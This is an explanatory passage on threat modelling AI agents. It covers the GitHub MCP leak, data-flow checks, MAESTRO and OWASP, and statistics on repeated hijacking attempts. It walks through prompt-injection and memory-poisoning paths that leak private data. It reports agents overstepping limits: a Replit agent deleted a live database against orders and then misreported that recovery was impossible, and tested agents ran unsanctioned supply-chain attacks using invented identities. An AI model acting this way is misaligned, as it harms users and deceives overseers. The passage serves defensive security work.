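As a safeguard, Claude Desktop asks the user by default to approve each tool call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking these requests carefully. A user who had asked only about public issues might well notice a request to open a private repository. However, Invariant says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, and that many ready-made injection detectors miss the attack. Invariant, which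 sells protection for agents, reports a successful demonstration but no success rate, so its post shows that the leak can happen but not how often a model would cause it.

### One request, thousands of possible paths

To see the leak, an analyst has to divide GitHub according to who can write to each part and who can read it. If the analyst instead draws GitHub as a single external entity, with one arrow to the agent and another back, the stranger's issue, the private files and the public pull request are all in the same box. The leak then begins and ends in that box, and both arrows look harmless because the user already trusts GitHub with her code.

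She also has to decide which arrows to draw. A fixed workflow that only summarises the issues on one public repository has one diagram, and it contains no arrow from a private repository because no code ever fetches anything from there. An agent, like the staff assistant, has far too many possible paths to draw one by one. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, examined 43 agents from public GitHub repositories and found an average of about 6.2 tools each. With six tools and a limit of five calls, the number of possible tool sequences is

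$$6 + 6^2 + 6^3 + 6^4 + 6^5 = 9{,}330$$

A seventh tool would raise it to 19,607.

Suppose one of the six tools reads issues, one reads files, one opens pull requests, and the other three play no part in the leak. In 544 of the 9,330 sequences, the agent reads both an issue and a file before it opens a pull request. Most of these could be ordinary work, since fixing a reported bug requires the same three calls. Even a complete list of tool sequences would not distinguish a bug fix from a leak, because they differ in the arguments. The same tool reads public and private files, and only the repository name changes.

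The list also goes out of date. If the user connects an email server a month after the review, the diagram gains an external entity, a source of strangers' text and a way out for her data. This requires no change to the agent's code, so a company that repeats its threat modelling only for new releases would miss it.

### Drawing every flow the permissions allow

The analyst can draw every data flow that the tools' permissions allow, as she could for the staff assistant, instead of predicting which path the agent will take. She assumes that anything in the prompt can influence any later tool call and end up in its arguments. Then she checks whether a stranger's text and private data can both be in the prompt when the agent calls a tool that sends data out.

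| Tool | Can bring in a stranger's text | Can read private data | Can send data to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues | Yes, from public repositories | Yes, from private repositories | No |
| Read files | Yes, from other people's repositories | Yes, from private repositories | No |
| Open a pull request | No | No | Yes, on a public repository |

The GitHub agent fails the check because each column contains a "yes" and nothing keeps the tools apart. The order of the first two steps doesn't matter. If the user had asked about a private file earlier in the session, its contents would already have been in the prompt when the stranger's issue arrived, and the agent would only have needed to publish them.

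The analyst can reach this result without estimating how often the model obeys a planted instruction. It is the same for all 544 sequences of tool calls and for longer ones, so it doesn't depend on the order of the calls. The analyst can repeat the check for each proposed fix. If the user gives the agent credentials for the public repository only, the column for private data becomes empty, but she can no longer ask about her private code. If she removes the tool for pull requests, the agent can explain a bug but not submit a fix. She would still have to check whether the application displays images from outside addresses, which is how data got out in EchoLeak.

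Invariant recommends a rule that limits each session to one repository. Ordinary code compares the repository named in each tool call with those in earlier calls and stops the agent if they differ. An agent that has read the public issues can't open a private repository, however the model behaves in that run. The agent can also no longer do tasks that involve two repositories, such as copying a fix from one to the other. The rule covers only the tools on its list. If an email server is connected, a stranger's issue could make the agent read the user's inbox and send the contents to the stranger without touching a second repository.

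The worst case is only as accurate as the analyst's knowledge of what each tool does. Santra and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which 10% to 13% of MCP tools did something different from their descriptions. In their example, two tools look harmless. The first fetches news and saves its access key for the news service in a store that both tools share. The second uploads the contents of that store to a server that keeps the user's preferences. An agent that calls both sends the key to a server that does not need it, and neither tool's description mentions this.

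Their program, ACaM, therefore analyses the agent's source code. It labels data as public, internal or secret and follows it between tools, files and shared stores. Since the model may call any tool, ACaM treats it as able to do whatever any of its tools can do. It tracks untrusted text separately, because secrecy labels alone wouldn't be enough to trace a stranger's message once it mixed with private data. When the program can't work out what a piece of code does, it marks the result as unknown instead of safe. It can't analyse remote tools whose code is unavailable, so a user who connects to another company's server would still have to rely on that company's description of its tools.

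The worst-case check flags many agents. For example, a programmer who wants help with bugs that strangers report in a product with private code needs an agent with the capabilities in all three columns. An analyst's report that such an agent is unsafe does little to help its owner decide whether to switch it off.

The check also cannot rank what it flags. It treats a path that the model takes in every attack the same as one it takes once in a million, and a leaked project name the same as a leaked password. ACaM found 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials in the 43 agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each exists in the code. It also found about 1,800 paths of medium to high impact, roughly 42 per agent, and a separate verification agent confirmed them. The researchers built working exploits for ten of the most serious findings. Several of those need no decision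 by the model, so an attacker could use them even against software that always ran the same way.

To rank such a list, a team has to consider impact and likelihood again. *MATRA* does this for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, and estimates how much restricted network access and narrower permissions reduce the risk from a successful injection. Those estimates can help a team choose between fixes, but they depend on judgements that the worst-case check doesn't require.

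### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives users a short version of the check that needs no diagram. It advises them not to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The GitHub server had all three in one set of tools. Willison's main concern is that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can block the routes by which data leaves its own product, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, but no vendor controls which tools a user combines.

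Willison accepts that a model may not follow a planted instruction every time, but he finds little reassurance in this. Filter vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

The three questions are quicker than a diagram, but only the diagram would show where ordinary code stops an agent from combining all three abilities, as Invariant's one-repository rule does for the GitHub tools. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can delete files, but has no private data and no way to send anything out, has just one of the three abilities, yet a stranger might still get it to destroy the user's work. Meta's Rule of Two does count the ability to change things, but unless the files count as a sensitive system, this agent has only two of the rule's three properties and would still be allowed to work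 unsupervised.

### What MAESTRO adds

The worst-case diagram shows only data flows, but several groups have published wider frameworks for agents. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but thinks it needs more on attacks against machine learning, interactions between agents and unpredictable decisions.

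An analyst using MAESTRO divides the system into seven layers and compares each with a list of threats. She then looks for attacks that cross layers, rates the threats, plans safeguards and keeps monitoring the system. For the GitHub agent, the first part might look like this:

| Layer | What it contains here | Example of a threat | On the worst-case diagram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Claude | A hidden trigger planted in the model | No |
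| 2. Data operations | The issues and files the agent retrieves | Altered data lead to incorrect behaviour | Yes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that connects the model to its tools | Malicious code in a library | No |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The computers that run the application and server | An attacker moves from one machine to another | No |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log of tool calls | Private data leak through the log | Only if she drew the log |
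| 6. Security and compliance | Any injection detector | An attacker evades it | No |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | GitHub and other connected services | An attacker gets the agent to misuse its tools | Yes |

The fifth layer is probably the most useful addition. If the log records the results of tool calls, it contains copies of private files, and anyone who can read the log can read those files without a pull request. The analyst can add the log to her diagram as a data store and repeat the check. A diagram of permitted flows is less suited to the threats in layers 1, 3 and 4 because, for example, malicious code in a library could create a flow that no permission was meant to allow.

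MAESTRO is less specific about the leak itself. Its closest entries are tool misuse and manipulation of the agent's goals, both in the seventh layer. An analyst could tick both without noticing that the agent can copy a private file into a public pull request. She can use the list to identify the kind of attack to look for, but she needs the diagram to find where it could happen. MAESTRO also requires her to assess the likelihood of each threat with a risk matrix. Huang names agents' unpredictability as a gap in older methods, but he doesn't explain how to estimate the likelihood of an action that the agent takes only in some runs.

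Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the alliance released for open peer review in June, has ten layers, up from seven. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) groups them into three domains, which cover infrastructure and knowledge, the agent's actions and environment, and governance and accountability. MAESTRO v2 treats identity management as a concern across the whole system. That fits the GitHub case, where the agent opened the pull request through the user's account, so the account name alone would not show whether she or the agent had written it.

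The security firm Bishop Fox gives a different reason for going beyond STRIDE. Its *Taking Maestro in Stride* argues that STRIDE breaks down because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, and it expects analysts to end up using both STRIDE and Maestro. This overlap matters less in the version of STRIDE used for the healthcare assistant, where the analyst checks a process for all six threats, so drawing the agent as a process leaves out none of them. Bishop Fox also argues that one process may treat an agent as a trusted insider while another has to treat it as a possible attacker. A standard diagram doesn't record this difference unless the analyst notes whose text the agent has read, as NCC Group recommends.

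### What OWASP's guidance adds

OWASP, which publishes the Top 10 for LLM applications, released a separate threat list for agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), in February of that year. The list began with 15 threats, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, and now has 17, according to Fidelis Security. In December, OWASP (2025) added a shorter Top 10 for agentic applications.

One entry in the Top 10, tool misuse and exploitation, describes the GitHub leak about as well as MAESTRO's entry of almost the same name. Another, memory and context poisoning, points to a weakness in Invariant's one-repository rule. Suppose the agent keeps notes between sessions. On Monday it works on the public repository, reads the stranger's issue and saves his instruction as a note. On Tuesday it works on a private repository, follows the instruction and saves some of the private data in its notes. On Wednesday it returns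 to the public repository and publishes that data. The rule never stopped the agent because each session involved only one repository.

An analyst who had drawn the memory as a data store could have found this path with the worst-case check. The threat list is useful because it reminds her to draw the memory. After finding the path, she could clear the memory between sessions or keep separate notes for each repository.

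OWASP's guide to threat modelling multi-agent systems (version 1.0, April 2025) applies the threat list to several agents working together and organises the analysis by MAESTRO's layers. If the user's company assigned one agent to read issues and another to write code, the guide would direct the analyst to the messages between them, which could carry a stranger's instruction from the first agent to the second. On the worst-case diagram, each message is another flow of untrusted text, so the second agent needs the same check as the first even if it never reads an issue itself.

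### Whether the frameworks find more

The available evidence is indirect. A direct test would give one team a worst-case diagram and another the same diagram plus MAESTRO or OWASP's list, then count the real flaws each team found.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats to agents. OWASP's agentic guidance ranked first. It gave at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats, but offered a direct and specific safeguard for only 14.5%. These figures measure what the documents cover, not whether reading them helps an analyst find more flaws in her own system.

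Many listed threats also lack a practical test. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had attacked working agents and published material such as code or prompts. Most of the 22 concerned single agents, and the attacks mainly targeted the prompt, the memory or the tools. Long-lasting threats and those that spread through complex groups of agents received less attention. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes only the studies they selected. Still, the evidence is strongest for attacks like the GitHub leak, which a worst-case diagram already shows, and weaker for the multi-agent threats that the newer guidance adds.

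*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, claims that STRIDE and similar methods cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. The Monday-to-Wednesday leak suggests that this claim is too strong, because an analyst can trace the leak using ordinary data stores and flows once she has added the agent's memory to the diagram.

*Beyond the Mandate*, a study of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, provides better evidence that a wider framework can be useful. The protocol lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf within limits the user has signed. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats, eight of which they rated as high risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own test system and demonstrated all eight in five attacks.

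One of the attacks depends on a software update that adds no data flow. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50, and a second agent checks that the payment limits match her request. The update rewrites only that agent's instructions, so that it accepts differences that the transaction seems to justify. The merchant then claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need a limit of $80, and the checking agent raises no warning. The user approves the higher limit, and the merchant charges her $80. The worst-case diagram is the same before and after the update, so an analyst would need to treat the agent's instructions as changeable and review them like code.

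In another attack, a competitor connects a server to a tool layer that several companies share and gives one of its tools almost the same name as a genuine one. Some of the shopping agent's requests then go to the competitor, who learns the details of live transactions. An analyst who drew only the intended connections would miss this attack, unless her worst case included every server that could answer a request under that name.

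These examples show that a broad review can find threats that a check of data flows misses, but they don't show that MAESTRO's layers were responsible. Aviv and colleagues also divided each transaction into five phases and compared five types of deployment, which may have helped as much as the layers did. They tested their catalogue's coverage against STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which an LLM lists threats from a description of the system, so the test doesn't show how MAESTRO would compare with a human analyst who had drawn every permitted flow.

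## Repeated hijacking tests: rating a threat that succeeds only sometimes

A diagram of every permitted data flow shows what a hijacked agent could do. To decide what to fix first, a team also needs to know how often an attack works, which depends partly on how many times the attacker can try. In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses "hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a task for the attacker.

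### Twenty-five attempts at each attack

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test bed from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary request, and the data the agent reads while carrying it out contain an instruction to do something else. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which was among the models most resistant to such attacks at the time.

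The repeated test covered five tasks that an attacker might set:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- sending a stranger the user's login code
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

The attacks' average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt at each to 80% after 25. CAISI does not define the second figure, but it presumably counts an attack as successful if at least one of the 25 attempts worked, since repetition alone would not raise the share of attempts that succeed.

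The 57% and 80% figures are both attack success rates, a term that can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeds. Readers can't tell which is meant from the percentage alone.

The model is old and newer ones resist these attacks far better, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between them is still informative. If every attempt at every task had been 57% likely to succeed, the probability of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, and the second score would have been practically 100%. It was only 80%, so some attacks must have failed every time CAISI repeated them.

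The average also combined very different harms. The malicious script succeeded often and could have let an attacker take over the user's computer. The theft of files succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against neglecting it for that reason. A team that averaged these results with the harmless email would learn little about its worst threat.

### The chance of at least one success

If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The attacker needs only one success, and the probability of that is

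$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a supplier has planted an instruction in a proposal, and the staff assistant obeys it in 2% of the runs in which it reads the proposal. After 50 such runs, the probability that the assistant has obeyed at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

This calculation assumes that every run has the same 2% chance. Suppose instead that 2% is an average over the tasks employees give the assistant, where half the tasks are immune and the other half have a 4% chance. If the attacker makes all 50 attempts on one task without knowing which kind it is, his chance of success is half of 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 44%. In the extreme case, the attack always works on 2% of tasks and never on the rest, so repeating it on the same task leaves his chance at 2%.

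Applying the formula to an average therefore overstates the effect of repeating a fixed attack whenever some tasks are more vulnerable than others. But an attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable can choose one of them. In the example with two kinds of task, this attacker would have an 87% chance of success.

The attempts also have to be independent. Random draws of tokens are independent, but if the assistant has saved something in its memory that makes the attack easier, many later runs may succeed together.

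### Results for newer models

Some developers now publish results for several numbers of attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports on the model's safety tests, uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The testers chose its 1,130 attacks from a competition because they worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on another Gray Swan benchmark, from November 2025.

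The last column shows what the formula would predict if every attempt had the average chance of success.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula applied to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

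The prediction is too high in every row, as expected if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The error is largest for Claude Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. A team that knew only the 4.7% figure would have expected the attacker to succeed almost every time, but the attacker failed in more than a third of cases.

Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Gray Swan published its own results in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds these public tests itself,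 although it also runs private ones for AI companies. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark, so the December scores may not be comparable with July's.

A second test in Anthropic's report shows how unevenly successes can be spread across scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. With extended thinking on, 0.54% of the attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of these were in one scenario, where the success rate must have been about 7.5%. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

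The share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, reduced successful attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in the same test from 7.14% to 5.11%. But the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. That rise may well be chance, but a team that saw only one of the two measures could draw the wrong conclusion about the probes.

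The success rate of hijacking attempts also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that used the model to handle forms on screen could not rely on the coding result.

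For other models, a team may find only an average. According to a mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison of developers, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's later average for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol as 3.77% and notes that this is not the probability of a breach in a working product. To estimate that probability, a team would also need to know how many attacks to expect and how well they work on its own tasks.

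### Attackers who change the attack

The formula describes somebody who keeps repeating the same attack. A real attacker can change it after each failure.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some office tasks, then tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Because the model was the same throughout, the 11% mainly reflected the weakness of the old attacks.

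A defence may look much stronger against a fixed list of attacks than against attackers who adapt. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on two small models trained this way. Attackers that rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. Rewriting does not explain the whole difference, because the first figure counts attempts and the second counts tasks, and the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on an undefended model.

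Cisco compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker adapts. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate in conversations rose from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% on Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% on Amazon's Nova Micro. Further attempts can't undo an earlier success, so the drop on Nova Micro means the two tests must have differed in more than the number of turns. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adapting.

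An attacker in a conversation sees each refusal and can respond to it, but a supplier who hides an instruction in a proposal, telling the model to send an email, may learn only that the email never arrived. Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests permissive because real attackers usually don't know the target's setup, and they risk being detected each time they try.

Attackers can practise elsewhere, though, even on a different model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models, all of which were successfully attacked at least once. Some families of attacks worked across many models and scenarios, and attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones.

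The success rate also depends on who is attacking. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. The average participant sent about 1,260 messages, which would almost guarantee a success if every message had a 2.8% chance. Many people probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill must partly explain why so few succeeded. A team that asks its own developers to try a few attacks may therefore get a much lower rate than a practised attacker would.

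### What a clean test proves

Suppose a team runs an attack 300 times and it never succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, and the formula shows how far above. If the rate is *p*, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, a result this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so a team that wants to show a rate below one in a million needs about three million.

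The same calculation applies to mistakes that involve no attacker. If a service handles a million runs a day, an upper bound of 1% allows 10,000 failures a day. For attacks, the team should count only the runs in which the model reads an attack. If that happens in one run out of 10,000, there are 100 such runs a day, and the same bound allows one successful attack a day.

The bound holds only for the inputs, model version and settings that the team tested. It also requires the 300 runs to be independent, which is hard to achieve because many attacks are near copies of each other. PIPETTE trained a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and 4,282 from another, then tried new attacks on both versions. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection was hijacked on 19 of 40 tasks and the other on 11. Help Net Security reports that the researchers attribute this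 partly to tools that keep rewording the same trick. A team that tests 300 rewordings of ten tricks learns a lot about those tricks but almost nothing about how the application would handle a new one.

A single setting can also change the result. When Cisco switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), none of the public benchmarks or model reports Cisco reviewed showed this kind of difference.

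The cleanest result in Anthropic's report is for agents that use a web browser. Professional testers' attacks were tried ten times in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 when both the probes and a classifier for outgoing actions were on. As the computer test showed, ten attempts in one scenario are not independent, so it is safer to divide 3 by the 129 scenarios than by all 1,290 attempts. This gives an upper bound of 2.3% of scenarios, rather than 0.23% of attempts, provided that the 129 resemble the ones the agent will meet in use.

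Willison (2026) discusses a test in which an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 injection attempts. The usual approximation, three divided by the number of attempts, gives a 95% upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate. He takes the result as a sign that developers' training against injection is working, but still advises against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. The advice is sound, because the bound does not cover attacks that nobody in the test thought of.

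According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, security specialists can give only statistical assurances for AI. That is true of the model's behaviour, but not of deterministic controls such as a block on outside email addresses.

### Whether to multiply likelihood by impact

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft proposes a way to rank rare threats. It objects to multiplying likelihood by impact because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. The low likelihood still gives the threat a low score, and the team feels justified in ignoring it.

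Microsoft would prioritise threats by impact alone, so that severe ones get attention however rare they are. Likelihood then shapes the response. People can review and escalate rare failures, while frequent failures need automatic controls. Every threat needs a planned response, and the team should still expect some risk to remain. Microsoft regards that risk as a normal property of non-deterministic systems, not an engineering failure. But it says teams should reconsider any feature they can't protect without unacceptable harm.

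One reply is that multiplying likelihood by impact works if the team measures likelihood per day instead of per run. Suppose a service has three billion interactions a day, and one in a million goes wrong at a cost of $100. That makes 3,000 failures a day and an expected daily loss of $300,000. The mistake was to label a rate per run "rare" and score it 1 out of 5. In an office that sends its assistant 2,000 requests a week, the same failure would happen about once in ten years and could fairly be called rare. Microsoft limits its criticism to systems of massive scale, so it might not object to multiplying in the office's case.

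The reply accounts for volume, but the team still needs a failure rate to multiply by it. After 300 clean runs, the team knows only that the rate is probably between zero and 1%. At a million runs a day and $100 per failure, that range puts the expected loss between zero and $1 million a day. For attacks, the team also has to guess how many will come, and attackers will send more if they find one that works. Impact is usually easier to estimate, because the agent's permissions show what it could reach.

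Ranking by impact alone can also put a smaller average loss ahead of a larger one. Suppose a company's service reveals one customer's address 50 times a day, at $200 each time, and the company expects the theft of its whole customer database once in 500 years, at $100 million. The small leaks cost about $3.7 million a year and the theft averages $200,000 a year, yet Microsoft's rule ranks the theft first. This may be right if the theft would bankrupt the company, since it can't spread the loss over five centuries. If the company could survive the theft, the rule directs money away from the larger problem. The rule also doesn't rank threats with equal impact.

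Human review of rare failures works only if somebody notices them in time. In the competition that CAISI analysed, participants had to hijack the agent and hide the hijacking from the user. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reports that they did both on every model. If the assistant has emailed a price list to a supplier, a reviewer who finds out the next morning can't get it back.

Microsoft offers no data on whether teams make better decisions with its method. Its shorter guide, *Complete AI threat modeling*, is less strict and has teams assess both impact and likelihood when they plan a response. A reasonable compromise is to use impact to decide which actions need a deterministic limit, regardless of test results. Teams can then rank the remaining threats by expected loss per day, calculated with both the best estimate and the upper bound of the success rate.

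### One register entry, rewritten

A threat register is a team's list of threats. Suppose the staff assistant's register lists the supplier's hidden instruction with a likelihood of 2, an impact of 4, the injection classifier as the safeguard and the status "mitigated". A later reader could not tell how the team chose the likelihood of 2 or whether it still applies.

To test it, the team writes 20 proposals, each with a different hidden instruction, and runs the assistant 30 times on each with the classifier switched on. The assistant sends the price list in 12 of the 600 runs, nine with one proposal and three with another.

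If the team treated all 600 runs as alike, it would report a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.5%. That interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is too narrow because runs with the same proposal tend to turn out the same way. The new entry therefore gives separate figures for the proposals and for the worst of them.

| Field | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
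| Threat | A supplier hides an instruction in a proposal, and the assistant emails him the price list | Unchanged |
| Impact | 4 | 4, because nobody can recall the email |
| Measured rate | Likelihood 2 | 12 of 600 attacked runs; 2 of 20 proposals worked at least once; the worst worked in 9 of 30 runs |
| 95% interval | None | 1% to 32% of proposals; 15% to 49% of runs with the worst one |
| Conditions | None | Model version and test date; temperature 1; classifier on; empty memory; one wording of the employee's request |
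| Not tested | None | Attacks rewritten after a failure; other languages; other requests |
| Exposure | None | About 40 summaries of outside documents a week |
| Response | Injection classifier | Code blocks email to outside addresses; an alert reports each blocked attempt; the classifier stays on |
| Status | Mitigated | Named manager accepts the remaining risk; team repeats the test after any change to the model, system prompt or classifier |

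The 2% average would have been a poor guide here, because the supplier needs only one effective proposal. If he writes the most effective of the 20 and ten summaries include it, the chance of at least one leak without the address check is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

An ordinary automated test is enough for the address check, but the team has to test the model and classifier over many runs. Common testing software does not support checks across many runs, such as "no more than 1% of runs attempt an outside email", so Huo and colleagues call for tools that do. Until such support is available, the team has to write these checks itself and record the number of runs each time.

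## Unauthorised actions without an attacker

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody attacks it and its user has asked for ordinary work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, which offers online programming tools. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. By his account, it then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent also reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored them. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

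The agent had valid access to the database, and the database carried out a well-formed command. Lemkin's order to stop was only text in the prompt, so it was a probabilistic control. He had used the agent for more than a week before the deletion, so a short trial might not have revealed the problem.

### Ten runs out of 122

Lemkin's case is a single event, with no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published such a count for a more serious kind of behaviour. AISI measures models' hacking ability by giving agents a challenge on a simulated computer network. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two of these networks. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity.

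AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all within 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and notes that the public cannot use the models in this configuration.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that they kept looking for ways to complete a hard task. In some runs the prompt mistakenly implied that no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

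AISI's figures imply the following split between the models. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen run contained no unsanctioned action.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Chance of missing it in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 79% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 97% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | – |

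Even a test of five Mythos 5 runs would have missed the behaviour about 31% of the time, if the runs were independent. The worst behaviour was probably rarer than the table suggests, because AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A tester who ran each agent in isolation would not have seen these interactions. The rates also reflect the faulty prompts, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

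Testers also have to monitor what each agent does while it works on the challenge. AISI's security team discovered the incident because its general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. A tester who recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge could have run all 122 tests without noticing the incident.

### Simulated attacks by a newer model

AISI then built a test for this behaviour in which another language model simulated the tools, the network and the people, so the model being tested could not reach any real system. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two earlier models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs depend on. The researchers again switched off Astra's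 cyber classifiers and ran each scenario five times.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports these percentages as completed attacks, but Souly and colleagues also count attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked.

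A company can't use 29.2% as an estimate for its own agent, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and most began with a summary of many failed attempts at the challenge. Astra also sometimes justified an attack on the grounds that the environment was simulated, and the researchers think this may explain part of the increase between models. But some runs ended before the agent could get any further, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

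The researchers tested a clearer instruction on the ten scenarios that had led to the most unauthorised actions by Astra. The original prompt named the networks in scope, and Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When they added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Someone who tested the improved prompt in only a few runs could easily have concluded that the problem was gone. If every run had the same 4-in-49 chance, a set of five runs would include no attempt about 65% of the time.

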